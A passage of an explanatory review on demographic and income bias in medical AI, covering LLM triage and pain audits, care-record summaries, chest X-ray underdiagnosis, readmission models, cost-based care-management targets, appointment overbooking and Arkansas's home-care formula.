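|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Two models undertriaged women relative to men, two showed no clear direction, and Nemotron tended slightly to undertriage men. On the same scale, only DeepSeek's effect is clearly larger than the French ones. The paper describes the models' effects as substantially larger, but it compares a ratio with a difference in percentage points.

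The share of pairs with different levels is a poor measure of sex bias because Gemini's ratings evidently also change with irrelevant details, such as which name a patient has. In an extra test, replacing a patient's name with another of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 18.5% of its ratings, while sending it the same case twice changed only 0.4%.

For chest pain, though, most of the changes disadvantaged women. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. This is the most worrying result in the study. Heart attacks are less common in young women, but *EQUITRIAGE* cites an older study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age.

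The age pattern in *EQUITRIAGE* contradicts Wong's. In *EQUITRIAGE*, older women fared worst, with a Gemini ratio of 2.13 for patients aged 65 and over, compared with 0.91 for those aged 18 to 44. In Wong's test, a newer Gemini model disadvantaged young women and treated the sexes alike at 65. A likely reason is that Wong used symptoms of a disease that is common in young women, whereas *EQUITRIAGE* averaged over many complaints, including chest pain. If so, the age group at risk depends on the complaint, and an audit has to cover each complaint separately.

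*EQUITRIAGE* also compared the ratings with hospital admissions. Among patients DeepSeek put on the same level, women's and men's admission rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This check is not sensitive enough to show whether the model's use of sex was justified, because a net shift of 4.4 points would change those admission rates by only about a point.

### Pain

Because ESI level 2 depends partly on pain, a model that gave less weight to women's reports of pain would also undertriage them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a precedent in human care, an emergency cohort in which men and women reported similar pain but 56% of the men and 45% of the women received an opioid.

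Young and Matthews, who also wrote *EQUITRIAGE*, found no such pattern in LLMs. In November 2026 they tested 17 models on 56 cases, changing the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction, and the models did not consistently rate women's pain higher or lower than men's. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, every difference in pain ratings was under about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

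The result for opioids is less certain. The other six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, more than the human gap of 11 points. The larger set narrowed the range of possible differences, mostly to within 10 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's sex. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%.

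The results may differ from those of *EQUITRIAGE* because of the cases used. When a patient has a broken thigh bone or had an appendix operation the day before, there is little doubt about the cause of the pain, so the model doesn't need to infer a diagnosis from the patient's sex. Tessler and colleagues likewise found the largest differences between groups in ambiguous cases. This explanation is only a guess, since the two audits also had different research questions.

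### How a summary can change the care a woman gets

An LLM can affect who gets care without rating anyone's urgency. Some social workers in England now use LLMs to summarise their long records on older people who need help at home. A care manager uses the summary to decide how quickly to act and to form a first impression of how much help the person needs. If the summary makes a woman's problems sound milder than a man's, she may wait longer or receive fewer hours of care.

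*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models describe men and women differently, using the records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record and had several models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by sex in tone, themes or choice of words. Google's Gemma did, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In its summary of the female version of the same record, it wrote that she was independent "despite her limitations".

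The overall difference was modest. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. Cho's review reports that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, but Rickman's counts do not support this. Both models date from 2024. Rickman did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care, but he expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some, though not all, of the false impression.

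Base rates don't justify the difference between the summaries, because a summary should report what is in the record, and the two records were identical. The errors would also be hard to catch. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in all the summaries from four models, so Gemma's errors in the women's summaries were mostly omissions. For one man it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while for the matching woman it wrote "health complications". That phrase is accurate, so a care manager who saw only her summary would have no reason to question it.

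## Unequal error rates in trained prediction models

Researchers also compare a model's predictions with what happened to real patients, because counterfactual audits cannot measure how often the model is wrong about them. A model has unequal error rates if its false negative or false positive rate differs between patient groups, such as people with Medicaid and people with private insurance. The best-known example is a set of models that received only X-rays, with no information about income or insurance.

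Whether a group's two error rates are both higher, or one is higher and the other lower, gives a clue about the cause. If a model is worse at telling sick from healthy people in one group, it will tend to make more of both errors there. If it instead gives that group lower scores, it will miss more of the group's sick members but raise fewer false alarms about its healthy ones.

### How the gaps arise

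One cause of unequal error rates is incomplete records. Suppose a model predicts asthma attacks from the number of earlier attacks in a child's record, and two children have had three attacks each. One family went to the clinic every time, so their child's record contains all three. The other family treated two of the attacks at home because they could not afford the visits, so their daughter's record contains only one. The model has learned that children with one recorded attack are at fairly low risk, and it cannot distinguish unrecorded attacks from attacks that never happened, so it gives her a score below the threshold. If she then has another attack, the prediction is a false negative.

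Missed diagnoses cause a different problem because they make the training labels wrong. If 100 women and 100 men have the same lung disease, and doctors diagnose it in 80 of the women and 95 of the men, the other 20 women and 5 men enter the training data as healthy. If the model can identify a patient's sex, it may learn that the same signs are less likely to indicate disease in women. The labels used to test the model usually come from the same records, so a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will look accurate, while one that detects the disease in all 100 women will appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

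Error rates can also differ between groups when the records are complete and every diagnosis is correct, if a disease is more common in one group and the model uses one threshold for everyone. Take 1,000 older patients, of whom 300 have a disease, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 100 have it. Half of the sick patients in each group have obvious signs on an X-ray. The other half have only a faint shadow, which 10% of healthy people also have. The model flags anyone whose probability of disease is above 50%. Since a patient with a faint shadow has a 68% chance of disease if older but 36% if younger, the model flags all the sick older patients and misses half of the sick younger ones.

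| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with a faint shadow | 150 | 50 |
| Healthy, with a faint shadow | 70 | 90 |
| Probability of disease, given a faint shadow | 68% | 36% |
| Does the model flag a faint shadow? | Yes | No |
| False negative rate | 0% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% |

The model misses half of the sick young patients even though all its probabilities are correct. This happens only because it uses age. If it didn't, it would give everyone with a faint shadow a probability of 56%, flag them all, and have the same error rates in both groups.

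### Chest X-rays marked "no finding"

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 707,626 X-rays of 129,819 patients. The images came from three public datasets, collected at a Boston hospital, Stanford and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. Newer kinds of model have since appeared, but later studies still use the same measure of underdiagnosis.

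The models could label an image with one or more diseases or with "no finding". If a hospital used such a model for triage, a sick patient labeled "no finding" would go to the back of the queue. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients who get this label. In the paper's terms, this is a false positive rate, because the model wrongly predicts "no finding", but it is a false negative rate for detecting disease.

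In the Boston data, the models underdiagnosed women, people under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people with Medicaid more often than other patients. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, and patients under 20 with Medicaid had one of the highest rates.

The evidence on income comes from far fewer than the total of 707,626 images. Only the Boston dataset includes insurance type, and only for patients who were admitted to intensive care at some point. About 9% of the images with this information came from Medicaid patients. The evidence on sex is mixed, because in the NIH data the models missed more men than women. The NIH hospital admits people whose diseases its doctors want to study, so its patients may be unusual.

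The models generally raised fewer false alarms in groups where they missed more disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that if these groups' images were merely harder to classify, the models would make more of both errors in them, and therefore conclude that the models were selectively labeling underserved patients as healthy.

### The dispute over the cause

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, but they do not claim that the models were fair.

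Bernhardt and colleagues object partly on the grounds that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford dataset, the label "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. With a single threshold, such differences can produce more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the healthier group. The table above shows the same pattern even though the model's probabilities were perfect, so the pattern does not prove selective underdiagnosis. The objection is strong for age but weaker for income, because Bernhardt and colleagues give no comparable figures for Medicaid patients.

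They also question the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. The software's "no finding" labels agreed only moderately with radiologists' own readings (an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). Because the team had split each dataset at random, any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. A biased model might then show no gap, and a fair one might show a gap because it recognised disease that doctors had missed. If the test labels can be trusted, so can the training labels, and the model could not have learned its bias from them.

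This second argument is a good reason to distrust the size of the gaps, but it does not explain their direction very well. A fair model that detected disease doctors had missed would appear to raise more false alarms about underserved patients, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer. Differences in disease prevalence between groups fit the results better.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a separate criticism, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Confounding means that a difference between two groups comes from something else that also differs between them. For instance, if Medicaid patients were younger than privately insured patients, age could explain part of a gap between the two groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare patients out of the insurance comparison for this reason, but the remaining groups could still have differed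 in age.

The original team answered both criticisms in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. In their first paper, they had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases, which they thought the models could amplify. They had also argued that a model puts sick people in a group at a disadvantage if it misses more of them, even when it does so because the disease is rarer in that group. That seems right about the harm, since a sick 19-year-old whom the model classifies as healthy is not helped by the fact that most 19-year-olds are well.

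The cause still matters for fixing the model. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for differences in frequency, for example by adjusting thresholds, whereas correcting for missed diagnoses may require experts to relabel the images. The frequency of disease also affects which group seems worse off. Among patients whom the models marked "no finding", women and young people were less likely than others to be ill, so the label was more reliable for them even though the models missed a larger share of their disease.

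### Later imaging studies

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their accompanying reports without disease labels. In part of the test, they compared the model with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images that other radiologists had diagnosed. On three findings, including fluid around the lungs, the model was about as accurate overall as the three radiologists, but its false negative rates differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

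This weakens the objection about labels, because gaps remained when radiologists supplied the labels. It does not answer the objection about frequency, since Yang and colleagues also used a single threshold for each finding. That explanation requires the model to infer a patient's demographic group from an X-ray, and they found evidence that it can. Given one X-ray of someone aged 18 to 40 and one of an older person, information inside the model could identify the younger person about 94% of the time. It could also be used to predict sex and, less accurately, race, which the radiologists could barely guess better than chance. The study has no data on income.

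*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) includes results by insurance group for 117 chest X-ray models. False positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups in all 117. The ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones differed significantly in 65, and the share of disease detected differed significantly in 27. So 52 models had different false positive rates despite no significant difference in ranking ability. The paper attributes race and gender differences to the shared threshold, and these figures suggest that the threshold also causes much of the insurance gap. However, the comparison combined patients from several hospitals, which may differ in both their patients' insurance and how sick those patients are.

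Fewer models differed in how much disease they detected, which is somewhat reassuring because missed disease is usually the greater danger to a patient. But sick patients are scarcer in the data, so gaps in detection are harder to find, especially for rare diseases. In the Boston test images that *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) uses, the rarest finding appears only 48 times. If 9% of those 48 images came from Medicaid patients, that would be about four images, far too few to estimate how often a model misses the finding in poor patients.

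### Childhood asthma

Research on asthma seems to offer direct evidence that incomplete records cause errors. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, summarises a Mayo Clinic study of models that predict whether a child will have an asthma attack within a year. For children in the poorest quarter on the HOUSES housing index, the balanced error rate (the average of the false negative and false positive rates) was 1.35 times the rate for other children. Razzano reports that 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others had missing records, and attributes the bias to these gaps.

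The records of 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others did not note how severe their asthma was. The model with the 1.35 error ratio did not use severity, so these missing notes cannot have directly caused its errors. It used earlier attacks, symptoms, hospital visits and two kinds of medication. The missing notes may still be a sign that poorer children's records were less complete in general.

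The test sample was also tiny, with 15 children from the poorest quarter, eight of whom had an attack. The model missed five of those eight (62%) and 12 of the 29 other children who had one (41%). If it had caught one more of the poorer children, the gap would have fallen from 21 percentage points to 9. The Mayo researchers describe the findings as preliminary.

Poorer patients do not always get worse predictions. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* tested models that predict childhood obesity and found that they performed slightly better for Medicaid patients than for the whole study population.

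### Dementia

*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* used the same housing index with many more patients. Its four models used five years of records to predict who would receive a dementia diagnosis in the following year. In the cohort with housing data, 3,041 people, these were the balanced error rates of one model, a random forest:

| | Poorest quarter | Everyone else |
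|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.7% | 26.9% |
| Women | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Both | 31.8% | 29.4% |

Overall, the model did slightly worse for poorer people. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but the confidence intervals (24% to 39% and 25% to 34%) overlap almost completely. More strikingly, the model did worse for poorer men but better for poorer women. A balanced error rate combines missed cases and false alarms, so the table does not show whether the model missed more of the poorer men who developed dementia or raised more false alarms about those who did not.

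The study counted the years in which each person had no recorded visit, which gives a rough test of whether sparse records explain the unequal error rates. Poorer people, as measured by the housing index, averaged 0.17 such years out of five, slightly more than the 0.12 for everyone else. On a state-level index of area deprivation, people in poorer areas averaged fewer such years than others (0.11 compared with 0.14), yet the random forest's error rate was 36% for them and 28% for the rest. Years without a recorded visit therefore cannot explain that gap, although records may be sparse in other ways, for instance if doctors write down less at each visit.

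The result also depends heavily on how poverty is measured. Only 12% of people in the poorest quarter on the housing index lived in an area classed as poor on the national deprivation index. In the study's other cohort, which had 19,572 people, three of the four models did worse for people in deprived areas, whether deprivation was measured by the national or the state index. The fourth did better for people in deprived areas when the state index was used.

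### Liver disease

In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt four kinds of published model that detect liver disease from blood tests, using a widely used Indian dataset of 441 men and 142 women. All four missed the disease more often in women. The gap was 24 percentage points for logistic regression, 21 for a random forest, 19 for naive Bayes and 3 for a support vector machine, though the last gap was not statistically significant. The models also produced fewer false positives for women, so they were giving women lower scores rather than simply being less accurate for them.

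One possible biological reason is that the same level of a liver enzyme can mean different things in women and men, so a model trained mostly on data from men may fit women less well. If so, more data on women should help. Straw and Wu tested this by generating synthetic records until there were as many women as men. The gap shrank to 13 points for the random forest, grew to 29 for logistic regression and hardly changed for naive Bayes, while the support vector machine now missed more men.

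The synthetic records made the numbers of women and men equal, but they also widened the difference in disease rates. In the original data, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease, compared with 31% and 54% in the enlarged data. This wider difference could lead a model to score women lower, so the experiment is a poor test of whether too few women caused the original gap.

### Readmission in Maryland and Florida

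In the largest of these studies, the errors run the other way for poor patients. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, examined 10.6 million hospital discharges in the two states. They tested the LACE score, a similar score called HOSPITAL, and a model from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), both in its original form and retrained on local data. A patient counted as low-income if they lived in one of the poorest quarter of ZIP codes. These are the results for Maryland:

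| Model | False negatives: low-income | False negatives: others | False positives: low-income | False positives: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 65% | 71% | 15% | 11% |
| HOSPITAL | 69% | 75% | 12% | 10% |
| CMS, original | 26% | 32% | 51% | 45% |
| CMS, retrained | 27% | 30% | 35% | 31% |

In both Maryland and Florida, every model missed a larger share of readmissions among better-off patients and raised more false alarms about low-income patients. The retrained model's 3-point difference in false negatives in Maryland was not statistically significant. LACE and HOSPITAL missed about two thirds or more of the readmissions in each group, which matters more than the gaps between groups.

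Low-income patients' higher readmission rate could explain the direction of the difference in error rates. In Maryland, 12.7% of low-income patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 10.6% of other patients. Low-income patients also had longer stays and more chronic illness, both of which raise a LACE score. Higher scores lead to fewer missed readmissions and more false alarms, the opposite of the pattern for young people in the X-ray study.

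Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some low-income patients whom the models flagged may have needed to return to hospital but delayed or could not get there, so their unmet need appears in the data as a false alarm. Better-off patients may sometimes have returned when their risk was low, which would appear as a missed case. This explanation is plausible and a good reason not to treat readmission as a perfect measure of need. But the data contain only visits that took place, and higher scores for low-income patients would produce the same pattern even if everyone had equal access to care.

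The error rates for LACE in Maryland imply that about a quarter of flagged patients were readmitted, whether or not they were low-income. Low-income patients had more false alarms because LACE flagged more of them, not because each flag was less reliable.

### When a false alarm helps and when it harms

Suppose a Maryland hospital uses LACE to decide which patients a nurse will phone after discharge. About 176 of every 1,000 low-income patients would get a call, compared with 129 of every 1,000 others. About 131 of those 176 calls would be false alarms, made to patients who would not have been readmitted within 30 days. These calls do little harm, and the nurse may discover that someone cannot afford their tablets or has no way to get to a follow-up appointment. Overprediction therefore brings low-income patients more help.

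About 83 of the 1,000 low-income patients would be readmitted without getting a call, compared with 75 of the others. The number is higher for low-income patients, despite their lower false negative rate, because more of them are readmitted overall. If the nurse can make only a fixed number of calls, flagging more low-income patients leaves fewer calls for other patients.

If a rehabilitation centre used the same score to turn away patients who seemed likely to end up back in hospital, it would refuse about 131 of every 1,000 low-income patients and 98 of every 1,000 others even though they would not have been readmitted. This use is hypothetical, because Wang and colleagues studied flags that lead to support. However, CMS has fined hospitals with excessive readmission rates since 2012, and a similar penalty could make any provider wary of high-risk patients.

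The effect of a false negative also depends on how the flag is used. A patient whom the model fails to flag misses the call if flagged patients are phoned, but gets a place if flagged patients are refused one. Better-off patients have the higher false negative rate, so if the centre refused flagged patients, then among people who will in fact return to hospital, it would admit a larger share of the better-off than of the poor. Both kinds of error would then favour better-off patients, even though the model and its error rates had not changed.

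## Measuring need by past cost, past use or attendance

Error rates calculated from the Maryland and Florida readmission data cannot show which patients needed to return to hospital but were unable to get there.

A model has the wrong target if it can predict that target accurately and still underestimate the needs of people who get less care. In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) call this "label bias", because the recorded answers a model learns from are called labels. Missing records are a different problem because they make the prediction itself wrong.

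### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The first sees her doctors as often as they advise, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The second can't afford her share of the bills, so she keeps half of her appointments and her care costs $6,000. Their insurer uses a model to predict what each patient will cost next year, and offers a care manager to anyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000. The model correctly predicts $12,000 for the first woman and $6,000 for the second. Only the first gets a care manager, although the second is just as ill and has more trouble getting treatment.

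In this example,

predicted cost = cost of full treatment × share of that treatment the patient gets

The second woman gets half the treatment she needs, so she would pass the $10,000 threshold only if her full treatment would cost more than $20,000. If cost rises in proportion to illness, she has to be twice as ill as a patient with good access to get the same help. More data would not help her, because the model would only predict her $6,000 cost more precisely.

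Her costs may rise eventually, since poorly treated diabetes can lead to kidney failure and dialysis. The model would then flag her, but too late for a care manager to prevent the damage.

### A care-management score trained on cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) found this problem in a commercial tool widely used in US health systems. The study examined the tool's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for a care management programme, which offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It also asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling anyone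 above the 55th percentile.

The tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool would therefore have passed an audit of its calibration for cost.

The researchers then compared the scores with how ill patients were. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse test results, with higher blood pressure, less well controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. These results are useful because, unlike a count of conditions, they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis.

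The gap arose because the hospital's Black patients had lower costs when equally ill. With the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The racial makeup of the patients selected would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients looked over-represented. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, but they were also much sicker on average. To estimate how many Black patients the tool had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from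 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure shows that the gap was large, but it is a poor forecast of who would be enrolled under a better tool. The simulation never added sick White patients from below the threshold, although there must have been many. It also used the illness that doctors recorded during the year being predicted, data no model could have had in advance.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues got better forecasts from three new models, which they trained on the hospital's data, changing only the target each model predicted. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

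| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. Predicting avoidable cost produced a little over half of that increase. Some health systems, such as UC Davis, predict emergency visits and unplanned admissions. These targets are probably better than total cost, but they still record only the care that people managed to get. The count of chronic conditions has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has recorded.

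Past treatment can also be the wrong target for a model to predict. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that decides when a patient's chest pain warrants calling the team that examines and unblocks heart arteries. If doctors used to send too few Black women for this procedure, a model trained on those decisions would also select too few.

Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled in the hospital's programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made their share 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made their share 26.9%.

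After the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. On past data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The company planned to include such changes in a future version, but the study does not report whether patients' health improved.

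Hospitals may be able to spot a bad target before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three targets using 1,024 patients (3% of the available data) and reports that samples this small were enough to identify the least biased target.

It is hard to know how many other vendors have changed their targets, because most of these tools are proprietary. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode from the US health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how much the industry had progressed since his study. Six months earlier, in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, Obermeyer (2025) had told Congress that proper evaluation can catch and prevent racial and other biases. But he said that for most tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates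 medical devices, there are few guarantees that anyone has tested them on new data representing the whole population.

He wants the FDA to test whether a tool predicts what its maker says it predicts. That test would catch a mistaken target only if the maker has to say what the prediction is for. The 2019 tool would fail as a predictor of need, but it would pass if its maker claimed only that it predicted cost.

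### Race and income in the 2019 study

Obermeyer and colleagues measured bias by race, not income. All their patients had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, so the study left out uninsured people and those who relied on Medicaid.

The researchers suggest two reasons why Black patients might generate lower costs than equally ill White patients. One is poverty, which can keep even insured people from care if they live far from a clinic, have no transport, or can't leave a job or a child. The other is race itself, through discrimination, mistrust or poor communication. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor, an effect that differences in income cannot explain. They did not measure how much each reason contributed, so the study does not show that the tool underestimated the needs of poor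 White patients, or that the racial gap would disappear among people with equal incomes.

A model trained on cost will underestimate the needs of any group whose care costs less than that of others with the same illnesses, whatever the reason. Low-income patients may well be such a group, but this needs checking in each population. Those who put off care may end up in the emergency department, which is expensive, and the readmission models in Maryland gave low-income patients higher scores. The spending gap is probably largest among uninsured people, but a score calculated from insurance claims cannot rank them.

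A hospital could check its scores for bias by taking patients with equal scores, grouping them by insurance type or neighbourhood, and comparing the groups' blood pressure and blood sugar.

### If the aim is to save money

A health system might reply that cost is the right target because the programme is meant to reduce costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since saving money was part of the programme's purpose and the most expensive patients might benefit most. Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten of the most widely used tools by how well they did it.

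A care manager cannot necessarily save money on an expensive patient. Someone who needs dialysis for life will cost a great deal every year with or without a care manager. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that cared only about money should therefore predict avoidable cost. Even predicting chronic conditions would pick out patients with almost as much avoidable cost as predicting total cost does. The top group accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs when the target was chronic conditions, compared with 18.7% when it was total cost.

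This reply also has a weakness, because neither illness nor avoidable cost measures how much a care manager would help. Some patients are too ill for the programme to help much, and others would recover without it. Health-based and cost-based targets rely equally on health systems' assumption that the people with the greatest needs benefit most.

Obermeyer's testimony gives an example where saving money and meeting need go together. Two thirds of implanted defibrillators, which cost up to $50,000 per patient, never fire. More than 300,000 Americans a year die suddenly of abnormal heart rhythms, many of them without a defibrillator because no doctor suspected the risk. A model that predicted these rhythms well could reduce waste and save lives by changing who gets the device.

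An insurer could still say that its only aim is to save money. Cost, or at least avoidable cost, would then be the right measure, and critics would have to object to the aim itself. The woman who costs $6,000 would get no help because the insurer could save little by helping her. The maker of the 2019 tool could not use this defence, since the tool's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs.

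### Predicting who will go home early

In the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, Marshall Chin, a doctor at the university's hospital, describes how the hospital nearly gave help to the wrong patients because it used a model that predicted who would leave early. To shorten stays, its data analysts planned to give the patients most likely to leave early a case manager, who would remove anything that might delay their discharge. The analysts started with clinical data and then found that adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate.

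People from poor or predominantly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer. The model would therefore have sent case managers mainly to richer, better educated, White patients. The analysts noticed this and were, in Chin's word, "horrified". They took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee, which began to develop formal checks for future models.

The predictions were sound, and adding the ZIP code improved them. The flaw was in using them to assign case managers, because patients who are likely to go home early are often those who need a case manager least. A patient may be well enough to leave but have nobody to help her at home, a problem a case manager can deal with. The original plan makes some sense if the only aim is to free beds, because an hour spent on someone almost ready to leave may free one sooner.

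Chin gives no figures, and the article he wrote with Rajkomar and colleagues sets the case in an imaginary hospital. The case is good evidence that competent people can make this mistake, but it doesn't show how many patients the mistake would have affected.

Deleting the ZIP code would have been only a partial fix, because the model would still have identified patients likely to have short stays, and clinical details can reflect hardship too. Predicting long stays instead seems better. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes a model that predicts which patients' discharge will be delayed, and its high-risk predictions depend mainly on disability, poor mobility and dementia. A hospital that sent case managers to those patients would be helping people who clearly need them.

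### Double-booking patients who may not come

Some clinics use a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and then book two of them into the same slot. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of not coming. Booking both instead of one cuts the share of slots in which the doctor has no one to see from 40% to 16%, but in 36% of slots both patients arrive and one has to wait. A patient who does turn up has a 60% chance that the other will too. A patient with only a 5% chance of missing her appointment would get a slot to herself.

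Even a perfectly accurate prediction can lead to an unfair result, because attendance is a poor measure of how much someone needs the doctor. A woman may miss an appointment because the bus did not come or her employer changed her shift. At her next visit, she waits longer because she missed the earlier one. The longer wait might make her less likely to come again, which would raise her predicted risk of missing appointments, though this is a guess.

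As Samorani explains in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, the software chooses a schedule that keeps down the combined total of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. If the patients most likely to miss appointments come mostly from one group, that group gets most of the overbooked slots, so its members can do most of the waiting even when the total is low.

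The published evidence concerns race. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (INFORMS, 2021), a release from the publisher of Samorani's research, cites studies in which Black patients waited 30% longer than others. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) tested a scheduler that also tries to minimise the racial difference in waiting time. In simulations and on real data, it eliminated the difference without significantly raising the schedule's cost. The same method could presumably work for income, but the clinic would need to know, at least roughly, which patients are poor.

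### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion with a formula for deciding how many hours of help at home disabled people on Medicaid would get. Care workers in the programme, ARChoices, help with tasks such as washing and dressing. The formula is a fixed set of rules, with no machine learning, that places people in "resource utilization groups" according to their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that it covered 8,800 people and limited most of them to fewer than 40 hours a week, with more for those who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe.

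Many people lost hours. A 2016 order by federal judge D.P. Marshall names two of them, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the plaintiffs, who had low incomes and profound physical disabilities, said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said hours typically fell from about eight a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

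Legal Aid of Arkansas, which was challenging the formula, says in *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts* that around 100 people sought its help in a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of them. It infers that the formula hurt the most severely disabled people worst. That may be right, but people whose hours had risen had no reason to seek legal help, so those who did may not be representative.

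The state defended the formula as objective. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that when the courts blocked the formula, a federal official refused to let nurses decide instead and called professional discretion "subjective". A fixed formula does give the same hours to two people who give the same answers, whatever the nurse thinks of them. But hours allocated consistently can still be too few. Legal Aid also reports that the official in charge of the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula.

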